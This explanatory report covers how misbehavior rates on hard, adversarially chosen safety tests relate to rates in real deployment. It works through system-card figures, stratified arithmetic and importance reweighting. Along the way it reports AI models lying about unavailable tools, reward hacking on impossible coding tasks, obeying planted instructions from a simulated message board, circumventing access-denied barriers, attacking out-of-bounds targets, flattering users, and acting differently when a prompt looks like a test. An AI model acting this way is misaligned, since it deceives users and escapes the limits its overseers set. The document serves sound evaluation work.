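# Estimating how often AI systems misbehave in real use from tests built to make them fail

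## What does a misbehavior rate on a hard test set measure?

Before a company releases a language model, its staff test how often it misbehaves, such as by deceiving the user, breaking the company's content policies, flattering someone who is wrong or cheating on a task. Testers mostly choose prompts that are difficult, severe or adversarial, rather than sampling what people ordinarily ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes this practice across the industry. An adversarially selected test set is a set of prompts that someone chose or wrote because models are likely to fail on them. Failure rates of 20% or 30% on such a set are not unusual. Deployment traffic, meaning the prompts, conversations and tasks that a model receives in real use, is mostly much tamer, and the same model may misbehave there in only a few of every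 100,000 replies.

Both numbers can be correct because they measure different things. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model, consist largely of rates on hard tests. A reader who wants to know how often the model will deceive somebody next month needs the rate in deployment traffic, and estimating that from the hard-test rate requires information that the test does not contain.

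### Prompts, units and graders

A misbehavior rate is a fraction that depends on the mix of test prompts as well as on the model. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI models, publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's figure for reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a scoring rule while defeating the purpose of the task) is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the tracker, gives rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In an average of this kind, each scenario counts for one twenty-fifth of the score, no matter how often working programmers encounter it. Replacing five easy scenarios with five hard ones would raise the scores without any change in the models.

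The unit of count matters about as much, because the same model can have very different rates per turn, per conversation and per user. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI count misbehavior per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. Others count conversations, tasks or users. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 2,000 turns and the failures are independent, a ten-turn conversation has about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one failure, and a user who has a hundred such conversations in a year has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Real failures tend to cluster in particular conversations and around particular people, so the share of users affected would be lower than 39%.

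Developers sometimes switch units within a single document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports factual errors both as a share of claims and as a share of responses with at least one error. If a response makes 20 claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 18% of such responses contain an error. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the standard safety tests cover only the model's final response in a conversation, while the tests with simulated users in mental distress cover every message the model sends. The same card reports that, over 15 attempts per scenario, attacks hidden in web pages and files had a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt would succeed less often.

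The measured rate also depends on the grader, the model or person that labels each response. At this scale, the grader is nearly always a model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, with separate written instructions for each type of misbehavior, to label only the last turn of each conversation. For deception and similar categories, they also gave it the tested model's private reasoning. A grader with stricter instructions, or without access to that reasoning, would produce a different rate from the same transcripts. The effect is large enough that Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's old test results to compare it with later models, because OpenAI had changed its graders in the meantime. OpenAI cautions readers of the Astra card against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards for much the same reason.

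*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. It recommends calling this figure an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because readers will take a probability of unsafe behavior to describe the world outside the test. That seems right, but the wording only helps readers who also ask which prompts the frequency came from.

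### How prompts get onto a hard test

Some hard prompts come from past failures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, test sets that recur throughout its system cards, consist of production prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI introduced them because models had nearly perfect scores on its older tests, which left no room to measure progress. To measure factual errors, OpenAI reruns conversations that users had flagged as containing a mistake.

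Choosing test cases because models have failed them lowers those models' scores. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test on conversations in which the user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, built around cases that existing models had handled badly. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave an acceptable response in 27.3% of them, and an updated version released that October did so in 92.6%. A model will do badly when rerun on cases it got wrong, even if those cases were a small share of the total, so the first result doesn't show that the August model failed nearly three-quarters of the people who came to it in such a state. Selection can also exaggerate the newer model's improvement. If that model had been no better overall but prone to fail on different prompts, it would still have scored higher than its predecessor on a collection of its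 predecessor's mistakes. The 65-point improvement is unlikely to be entirely an artifact of selection, but some of it may be.

Testers also write scenarios from scratch, usually around a trigger, a feature of the context that makes a given misbehavior much more likely. A broken tool is a trigger for deception. In one test in the Astra card, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally call for a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to admit that the tool was unavailable. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, a trigger might be a user who presents a delusion as fact and plainly hopes for agreement. The mental-health test described above is similar, but its grader checks for policy violations rather than agreement. The usual trigger for reward hacking is a task with no honest solution. Williams and colleagues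 ran one such test using impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating.

Scenario writers often revise their scenarios several times. OpenAI built a simulated message board, filled it with instructions to leak private information or approve illicit access, and repeatedly revised it to draw out bad behavior from agents that came across it. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none. The 52% depends on the designers' skill as well as Sol's behavior, and a less persuasive board would have lowered the rate.

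Automated search uses models instead of people to write the test prompts. For its tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI instructs attacker models to jailbreak GPT models and collects the resulting prompts into a fixed set. In other tests, the attacker reads the model's answer, changes its approach and tries again over many turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, where people do the searching. In all these tests, the failure rate depends on how long and how cleverly the attacker searched. Allowing a hundred attempts yields a higher failure rate than allowing ten, and neither limit necessarily matches the effort that real users put in.

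A single test can combine these routes. For one cybersecurity test, OpenAI selected the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an existing academic benchmark, and added a temptation by planting an extra target in the surrounding software that the model was not supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases.

OpenAI's October 2025 addendum, the GPT-5.5 Instant card and the Astra card contain the same sentence about tests built from past failures: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The Astra card attaches similar caveats to its tests for users under 18, jailbreaks, user-flagged factual errors and deception in coding. These caveats do not always accompany the numbers. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when facing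 a difficult or impossible task, compared with 0% for Astra. The system card, but not the post, states that OpenAI adversarially selected the hardest problems for its test of this kind and that the result does not describe normal production use.

### From conditional rates to a deployment rate

A short piece of arithmetic connects the two kinds of rate. Sort everything a model might encounter into kinds of context that do not overlap and that together cover all of its traffic. Each kind is a stratum. For stratum k, let p_k be its share of deployment traffic and m_k the conditional misbehavior rate, which is how often the model misbehaves given a context of that kind. The deployment rate R is the sum over all strata of how common each one is times how often the model fails in it:

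R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

When a stratum is defined by a trigger, its share p_k of deployment conversations is the trigger prevalence. If a trigger is present in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the model fails in 30% of those, these failures add 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points, to the deployment rate.

The overall rate on a test set follows the same formula, but with shares chosen by the test's designers. An invented example with two strata shows how much the shares alone can change the overall rate.

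| Kind of context | Misbehavior rate within it | Share of test set | Share of deployment traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 30% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Trigger absent | 0.01% | 20% | 99.9% |
| **Overall misbehavior rate** | | **24%** | **0.04%** |

The test rate is 600 times the deployment rate, even though the model behaves identically in both columns. The test rate would have been 30% if the designers had put the trigger in every prompt, and about 6% if they had put it in a fifth of them. A quarter of the deployment rate in the example comes from contexts without the trigger, where failures are very rare but traffic is enormous. An estimate that only multiplied the trigger's failure rate by its prevalence would therefore be a quarter too low.

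Yu and colleagues propose a version of this calculation for harmful requests. For each category, they multiply the share of requests that the model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, with prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, which most readers would call similar. Hate requests are nearly three times as common in WildChat (14 in 10,000 against 5), and the estimated exposure is about 7 per 100,000 queries for hate and 1 per 100,000 for self-harm. Counting every request that the model does not refuse as a failure gives the benchmark's grading more credit than it may deserve, but the ranking of the two estimates is still informative.

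The GPT-5.5 Instant card uses a cruder conversion. To test for gender stereotypes, OpenAI uses more than 600 prompts on which an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias. OpenAI describes these prompts as ten times as hard as standard traffic, so it divides the result by ten. Using one divisor throughout is correct only if the set is harder than ordinary traffic by the same factor for every model. There is no particular reason to expect this for a model whose weaknesses differ from GPT-4o-mini's. A more careful method is to weight each prompt by how much more common it is in traffic than in the test.

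The formula is true by definition if all its terms use the same unit and the same grader, but the terms are hard to estimate. A hard test provides estimates of m_k for the strata its designers thought of, and the shares p_k have to come from another source. The m_k measured in the test also has to match m_k in real use, and it may not if a written scenario differs from its real counterpart in a way that affects the model's behavior.

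### What hard tests are for

Hard tests do some things much better than a random sample of traffic, most plainly finding failures. A tester who suspects that agents look for workarounds when their access is blocked can build fifty test cases with blocked access in an afternoon, while a random sample might contain none. OpenAI devised the ExploitGym test with the planted target after agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Difficult problems from that benchmark had played a central part in the incident. The test let OpenAI check whether the next model still responded to the trigger that the incident had suggested.

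Hard tests also make it possible to compare models with fewer runs. In another test in the Astra card, the model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, partway through an office task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Detecting a difference that large takes about 15 runs per model, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power). If two models misbehaved in 2 and 1 of every 10,000 replies in ordinary traffic, detecting the difference would take about 235,000 replies from each. The comparison holds only for the contexts in the test, so a model that misbehaves less there could still misbehave more elsewhere.

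Random sampling is likely to miss severe, rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations: a sample of 1 million would have roughly a 10% chance of containing even one. A written scenario can test the situation directly, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI notes that Astra's zero attacks on the planted targets come from two services in one kind of challenge and do not establish that the model would respect every boundary. For deliberate misuse, the conditional rate may be the more important number, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon supplies the triggering prompt himself and keeps trying.

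## How far do test rates lie from rates in real traffic?

The 600-fold gap in the example above was invented, but OpenAI has published enough figures to calculate real ones. Williams and colleagues cover nine categories of disallowed content (output that OpenAI's policies forbid) for four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each model, they give the failure rate on Challenging Prompts and the production rate, which is the rate their graders found in ChatGPT traffic after release. The test rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and Williams and colleagues recomputed those for GPT-5. The production rates come from about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the earlier models.

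These figures are for GPT-5.4. The last column is the ratio of the two rates, both expressed per 100,000. For violence, it is 16,900 divided by 13.7.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Production rate per 100,000 turns | Test rate ÷ production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
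| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing (help with violent crime) | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing (help with other crime) | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The ratio for violence is about 20 times the ratio for sexual content, so no single discount factor converts the test rates into production rates. For the seven categories with a nonzero test rate, the best compromise is to divide by about 250, the geometric mean of their ratios. That would put violence at 68 per 100,000 turns, five times too high, and sexual content at 27, four times too low. A developer would probably do worse, since the 250 was calculated using the production rates the developer would be trying to estimate.

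The test does better at ordering the categories. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. Harassment is near the top of both columns, and extremism and self-harm are near the bottom. Violence is the main exception, ranking second on the test and fifth in production. Someone deciding which category to work on first would get some guidance from the test rates, but would put violence ahead of sexual content even though sexual content is eight times as common in production.

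All of these figures come from one developer and a filtered part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations with "Thinking" models, which reason before answering, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history), Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, the coding agent Codex, API traffic, and any conversation with a file attached. People may well keep their most sensitive requests for Temporary Chats, in which case the rates across all of ChatGPT would be higher than those in the table.

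### Categories with no failures on the test

GPT-5.4 passed every Challenging Prompt on non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In production, it gave disallowed help with non-violent crime 11.4 times per 100,000 turns and produced disallowed extremist content 4.6 times per 100,000. Because the test failure rates were zero, multiplying them by a discount factor could not have predicted either production rate. Failures on non-violent wrongdoing were also three times as common in production as failures on self-harm, even though the model failed some of the self-harm test prompts.

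A model that passes every prompt in a finite test can still have a failure rate above zero. If it passes all n prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate for prompts of that kind is roughly 3/n. OpenAI does not give n for any category in its system cards, but *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that another model scored 98.9% on the extremism prompts, which requires at least 87 graded responses. If the set still had 87 when OpenAI tested GPT-5.4, the 95% upper limit on that model's failure rate for such prompts would be about 3.4%. A larger set would lower that limit but would not measure how often other kinds of prompt lead to extremist content.

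The production figures could also be wrong. A grader that mistakenly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000 to the measured rate, which is nearly the whole figure for non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues used validated graders but say they may be imperfect, and they don't give a false-positive rate for each category. Sampling error is a smaller worry, because the extremism rate corresponds to about 32 flagged replies, enough to estimate it to within about a third either way.

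The extremism test produced the same 0.0% for all four models, while the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000. The test therefore missed a nearly sixfold increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because the GPT-5.2 rate is based on about two flagged replies. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the limit of what its replay method can measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. The GPT-5.2 rate is barely above that limit, but the GPT-5.4 rate is well above it. The missed increase matters because OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts for launch decisions, according to the same summary.

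### The ratio for one category changes between models

A developer might use a separate factor for each category, taken from an earlier model. This would work only if each factor stayed about the same from one model to the next. These are the ratios for all four models, calculated from the same paired figures and rounded to the nearest ten. Extremism is missing because its test rate was always zero.

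| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 910 | 1,310 | 940 | 350 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 380 | 930 | 130 | 280 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |
| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 50 | 210 | 80 | 180 |
| Sexual content | 80 | 120 | 40 | 60 |

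The ratio for violence is fairly stable, and the ratio for harassment is stable for the last three models, but the ratio for hate fell nearly ninefold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.2's test rate of 2.1% would have predicted 2 hateful replies per 100,000 turns, but Williams and colleagues observed 17.8. They also tried a more flexible conversion, fitted separately to each category's history. Its accuracy is discussed later with the other forecasts.

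Some of the instability comes from the test scores. OpenAI has published Challenging Prompts results for GPT-5.2 in three successive system cards. The model's failure rate on violence was 4.7% in December 2025, 9.1% in March 2026 and 12.3% in April 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). With a production rate of 11.4 per 100,000, the ratio of test rate to production rate could be 410, 800 or 1,080, depending on the card. GPT-5.1's failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing fell from 16.3% in the March card to 1.0% in the April card, which would cut its ratio from 690 to about 40.

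OpenAI warns that it scores the latest version of each older model and that results vary somewhat between runs, but neither seems likely to explain a sixteenfold drop. A change to the prompts or the grader is a better guess, though OpenAI does not give a reason. OpenAI did explain why GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate prompts. It traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so a ratio calculated from that score would have partly measured the grader's mistakes.

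Harassment is the most encouraging category. The scores of the three older models did not change between the March and April cards, and GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the test prompts. OpenAI replayed recent conversations and forecast that GPT-5.5 would violate the harassment policy in about 0.056% of turns, before any safeguards outside the model. The test rate is about 320 times the forecast, close to the ratios of 340 and 330 for the previous two models. Because the 0.056% is a forecast, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an observed production rate would be.

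### When the two rates move in opposite directions

A lower test rate for a newer model doesn't guarantee that it will behave better in production. The clearest example in the paired figures is sexual content. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the test failure rate fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

The fall in the test rate from 6.6% to 3.9% may be due to chance. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, it is statistically significant only if each model answered more than 500 prompts, and OpenAI doesn't publish the number. When OpenAI rescored the two models for the April card, the gap was much smaller, at 6.7% and 6.0%. The rise in production is too large to be chance, with roughly 106 flagged replies for GPT-5.1 and 177 for GPT-5.2 in samples of about 200,000. However, OpenAI's March card implies a rate of 59.5 per 100,000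 for GPT-5.2, only slightly higher than GPT-5.1's, and OpenAI has not reconciled the two estimates. The test clearly failed to predict a rise, but the size of that rise is uncertain.

Selecting hard prompts can't fully explain this case. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 answer ordinary conversations from GPT-5.1's traffic, and that method predicted a fall too, from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000.

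The evidence for a second reversal, in emotional reliance, is stronger. This category covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the model. OpenAI tests for it separately from Challenging Prompts, using simulated users who hold long, adversarial conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of test replies that broke the policy fell from 4.7% to 1.5%. A reader of the March card would have expected an improvement, but the production rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 turns. The April card repeats the test scores. The March card gives a higher production estimate for GPT-5.2, about 16 per 100,000, but the rate would still have doubled from that figure.

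For violent wrongdoing, the test rate and the production rate moved in opposite directions at every model change. Over the four models, the test rate went from 1.8% to 4.1%, 2.1% and 2.9%, while the production rate went from 35.2 to 19.7, 24.9 and 15.9. With test rates this low, each change might reflect only a handful of prompts, so the pattern is probably noise in the test more than a real inverse relationship. Such noise would still make the test a poor guide to the direction of change. Over all nine categories and three model changes, the test indicated the right direction in 16 of 27 cases.

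### Deception and sycophancy

Williams and colleagues give no Challenging Prompts rates for deception, but OpenAI's system cards contain rougher pairs of rates. The first two columns below are from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares GPT-5 with an older reasoning model, o3. The other two are from the December 2025 card.

| Where OpenAI measured deception | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
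|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production or production-like traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that drew deception before | – | – | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Coding tasks that can't be completed | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Web searches with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |

The ratios here are much smaller than those for disallowed content, ranging from 1.2 for GPT-5.1 with broken tools to 55 for GPT-5.2 with missing images. Most of the difference is probably because the production rate covers every type of deception that OpenAI tracks, including invented citations and answers that sound more confident than the model's private reasoning, while each written scenario covers one situation. A fairer comparison for the broken-tools test is the narrower category of lying about tools, which Williams and colleagues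 found in 65.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 turns. Dividing GPT-5.2's 9.1% on the test by that rate gives a ratio of 140, in the same range as the ratios for disallowed content. This category is still broader than the test, since a model can also lie about a tool that works.

The production rates for deception also depend on the grader's accuracy. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that the grader caught 84% of deceptive replies and that 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive. If deception was more common in that dataset than in ordinary traffic, a larger share of the production flags would be false alarms.

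The tests again did not reliably predict whether the production rate would rise or fall. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, deception in production fell by almost four-fifths, while the rates on tests with impossible coding tasks and missing images rose. OpenAI attributes part of the missing-image result to prompts with strict formatting rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer. GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule and make up a number. Its deception rate was 89% on those prompts and 54% on more lenient ones. The rate on prompts modeled on past deceptive traffic also fell, as one would hope for a test closer to real use. But this is a single comparison, and Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations.

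For sycophancy, OpenAI has published only relative changes in production, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio of test rate to production rate. The relative changes in tests and production are similar, though. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it as ChatGPT's fast default. In early trials on live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

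## How does importance reweighting correct for the choice of prompts?

Importance reweighting applies a separate correction to each prompt, because a hard test overrepresents some prompts far more than others. Dividing every test rate by the same number would ignore those differences. If a kind of prompt appears 500 times as often in the test as in real use, each failure on it counts for one five-hundredth of a failure, and if it appears a fifth as often, each failure counts five times.

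Statisticians call this method importance sampling, and it is much older than language models. They use it to estimate the chance of events, such as blackouts or the failure of an insurance company, that a plain random simulation would almost never produce. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) describes the procedure as taking more samples from the important region, which designers of hard safety tests already do, and then correcting for the distortion.

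### The weighted average

Let p(x) be the probability that a prompt drawn at random from deployment traffic is x, and q(x) the probability that a prompt drawn from the test is x. Here x includes everything the model receives before it replies, such as earlier turns, system instructions and the output of tools. Let m(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves when given x. The deployment rate R is the average of m(x) over deployment traffic:

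R = Σ p(x) m(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, as long as q(x) is not zero:

R = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × m(x)

The fraction in brackets is the importance weight, w(x): how common a prompt is in deployment traffic divided by how common it is in the test set. The sum is now an average over test prompts, so test results are enough to estimate it. A tester draws n prompts from q, runs the model on each, and records yᵢ = 1 if the model misbehaves on prompt xᵢ and 0 if it does not. The estimate is the weighted mean of the failures:

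R̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test would equal R, however skewed the choice of prompts.

Often the tester knows the weights only up to a constant factor. She may know, for instance, that the test overrepresents one kind of prompt ten times as much as another without knowing how common either is in absolute terms. The self-normalized version handles this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

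R̃ = Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

Any constant that multiplies all the weights cancels in R̃. R̃ also stays between 0 and 1, whereas R̂ can exceed 1 if a few failures have very large weights. However, R̃ is slightly biased because its numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample. Elvira (2018) notes that this bias quickly vanishes as the sample grows.

### A test of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will claim to have finished work it hasn't done. Of 1,000 prompts, 500 put the model under high pressure (for example, with a broken tool and a user who threatens to complain), 300 put it under mild pressure, and 200 are ordinary requests. All figures in this example are invented.

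| Type of prompt | Share of test (q) | Share of deployment (p) | Weight (p/q) | Failure rate | Contribution to deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 50% | 0.1% | 0.002 | 30% | 0.030 points |
| Mild pressure | 30% | 2% | 0.067 | 5% | 0.100 points |
| Ordinary | 20% | 97.9% | 4.895 | 0.1% | 0.098 points |
| **All prompts** | **100%** | **100%** | | **16.5% (raw)** | **0.23%** |

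The raw failure rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or 16.5%. The developer reweights it by multiplying each failure by its weight. Of the expected failures, the 150 under high pressure count for 150 × 0.002 = 0.3, the 15 under mild pressure count for 1.0, and the 0.2 on ordinary prompts count for 0.98. These add up to about 2.3 weighted failures per 1,000 prompts, so the reweighted rate is 0.23%, about one-seventieth of the raw rate. The weights sum to exactly 1,000, so the self-normalized version gives the same rate.

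High-pressure prompts account for 91% of the raw failures but only 13% of the reweighted estimate. Ordinary prompts account for 43% of the estimate, but the test includes 200 of them, and at a failure rate of 0.1% they produce an average of 0.2 failures per test. In about 82% of tests like this one, no ordinary prompt fails and the estimate is near 0.13%. In another 16%, exactly one fails and the estimate is about 0.62%. The estimates average 0.23% over many tests, but hardly any single test gives a figure close to that. The standard error, which is the typical distance between one test's estimate and the true rate, is about 0.22 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

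The developer would probably not notice this error. The usual formula for the standard error of a self-normalized estimate, given in Rebeschini's Oxford lecture slides, uses the spread of the observed results. In a test with 150 high-pressure failures, 15 mild ones and no ordinary ones, it gives a standard error of 0.03 percentage points and a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.18%, which excludes the true rate. The formula treats a group of prompts with no observed failures as if failures there were very rare. But if 200 ordinary prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the ordinary failure rate is still about 1.5%, and the deployment rate could then be as high as 1.6%.

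### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted prompts that would carry as much information as the weighted sample. Owen gives the standard formula:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 4,794, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 4,794, or about 209. This is only slightly more than the number of ordinary prompts, so the other 800 prompts add almost nothing to the effective sample size.

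Owen warns that the formula treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, which is seldom true. In this example, the large weights belong to prompts on which the model rarely fails, so their results vary less than the formula implies. Calculating the variance directly shows that the test is equivalent to about 470 prompts drawn at random from deployment traffic, rather than 209. The developer would still have learned more about the deployment rate from 1,000 random prompts, which would give a standard error of 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.22.

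Effective sample sizes can be far smaller than this. Owen simulated a software project with ten tasks of random length to estimate the chance that it would take more than 70 days. To make long projects more common, he quadrupled the average length of every task and then reweighted the results. His 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them had more than two-fifths of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and ran 200,000 simulations, which raised the effective sample size to about 7,470. A test designer who makes prompts unusual in ways that have no bearing on failure loses information in the same way. Rebeschini points out that when one weight dwarfs the rest, the estimate is just the outcome for that one sample. For misbehavior, the estimate would be roughly 0% or 100%.

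In the three-type example, ordinary prompts account for almost 99% of the variance, though the designers thought them least worth testing. Adding 5,000 high-pressure prompts and recalculating the weights would leave the standard error at 0.22 points, while adding 5,000 ordinary prompts instead would cut it to 0.05.

### Overlap

Reweighting works only if every kind of prompt found in deployment has some chance of appearing in the test set, a condition called overlap. If a kind of prompt is missing from the test set, no weight can correct for it, because there are no results to multiply.

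Suppose the developer drops the ordinary prompts from the example and uses 625 high-pressure prompts and 375 mild ones. The plain estimate R̂ becomes 0.13% however many prompts she adds, because it implicitly assigns a failure rate of zero to the missing 97.9% of traffic. The self-normalized estimate R̃ comes to 6.2%, 27 times the true rate, because it implicitly gives the missing traffic the same failure rate as the pressured traffic. Owen's condition is therefore stricter for the self-normalized version, which needs even the prompts on which the model never fails, while the plain version can omit them.

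When the weights are on their true scale, a tester can check that they average about 1. Without the ordinary prompts they average 0.021, which means the test covers only 2.1% of deployment traffic. A tester who knows the weights only up to a constant factor can't make this check.

Test sets built from past failures have their own overlap problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that OpenAI drew its Challenging Prompts at random from conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. A prompt's chance of entering the set would then be proportional to how common it is times the earlier model's failure rate on it. Dividing p by q leaves a weight proportional to one over that failure rate. A prompt on which the earlier model failed one time in 10 would get a relative weight of 10, and a prompt on which it failed one time in 100,000 would get 100,000. Prompts on which it never failed could not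 enter the set, so reweighting can't recover any failures the new model has on them. This may partly explain why the extremism prompts missed GPT-5.4's failures in production.

### Accurate weights

Errors in the weights cause errors in the estimate that more test prompts would not reduce. If mild pressure occurs in 4% of deployment traffic rather than 2%, and ordinary requests make up correspondingly less, the true rate in the example is 0.33% instead of 0.23%.

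In classical importance sampling, the statistician has formulas for both p and q because she simulates from a known model and chooses the distorted version herself, but a safety tester usually has neither formula. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers publish benchmark scores weighted to match deployment, and it lists the information this would require for several well-known benchmarks. MT-Bench, a small fixed set of chat prompts, would need data on the mix of prompts in deployment. Chatbot Arena, where the public supplies the prompts, is closer to ordinary use but reflects its own visitors, who would have to be weighted to match the target population. These benchmarks measure quality rather than misbehavior, but a safety benchmark would need the same data.

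### The same behavior on the same prompt

The derivation used the same function m(x) for the test and deployment, which assumes that the model is equally likely to misbehave on a given prompt in either setting. Statisticians use the term covariate shift for cases where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) credit the term to Shimodaira in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*.

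Sugiyama and colleagues studied how to predict a statistical model's errors on inputs distributed differently from the ones it learned from. They proved that weighting each observed error by p/q gives an almost unbiased estimate of the average error on the new inputs. The proof requires the outcome for a given input to follow the same distribution in both settings, but it makes no assumption about the kind of model or the way errors are scored, so it covers pass-or-fail scoring. They also tested the method on an artificial problem with one input variable and 150 data points, using the estimated errors to choose a setting for the model. The setting chosen with unweighted errors led to an average error of 0.356 on the new inputs. Weighting reduced this to 0.077, close to the best possible 0.069. Results were similar when they estimated p and q from data instead of using the true distributions.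 The method can therefore work well when its conditions hold, but each input in this test was a single number, which is much easier to handle than a conversation.

If the model behaves differently in testing and deployment, the correction fails even with perfect weights. Suppose the ordinary prompts in the example are short and tidy, while real ordinary requests come with long, messy histories that raise the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The true deployment rate is then 0.42%, but the reweighted estimate is still 0.23% on average. A model may also change its behavior because a prompt looks like a test, as most of the models in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) did when researchers rewrote test-like prompts to resemble real use. The direction of such changes differed between model families in pilot results from *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), but those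 differences largely disappeared with another grader.

Weights are not always necessary. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that p/q is the best weight, in large samples, for fitting a statistical model of the wrong form, but that equal weights are better when the form is right. A tester who knew the form of the relationship between a prompt's features and its failure rate could therefore fit that relationship to the unweighted test results and average its predictions over deployment traffic. The raw failure rate amounts to a model in which every prompt is equally likely to fail, which is badly wrong for a hard test.

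### Estimating weights with a classifier

When prompts do not fall into a few clear types, a tester can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. She needs a sample of each but does not have to grade any responses to the deployment prompts.

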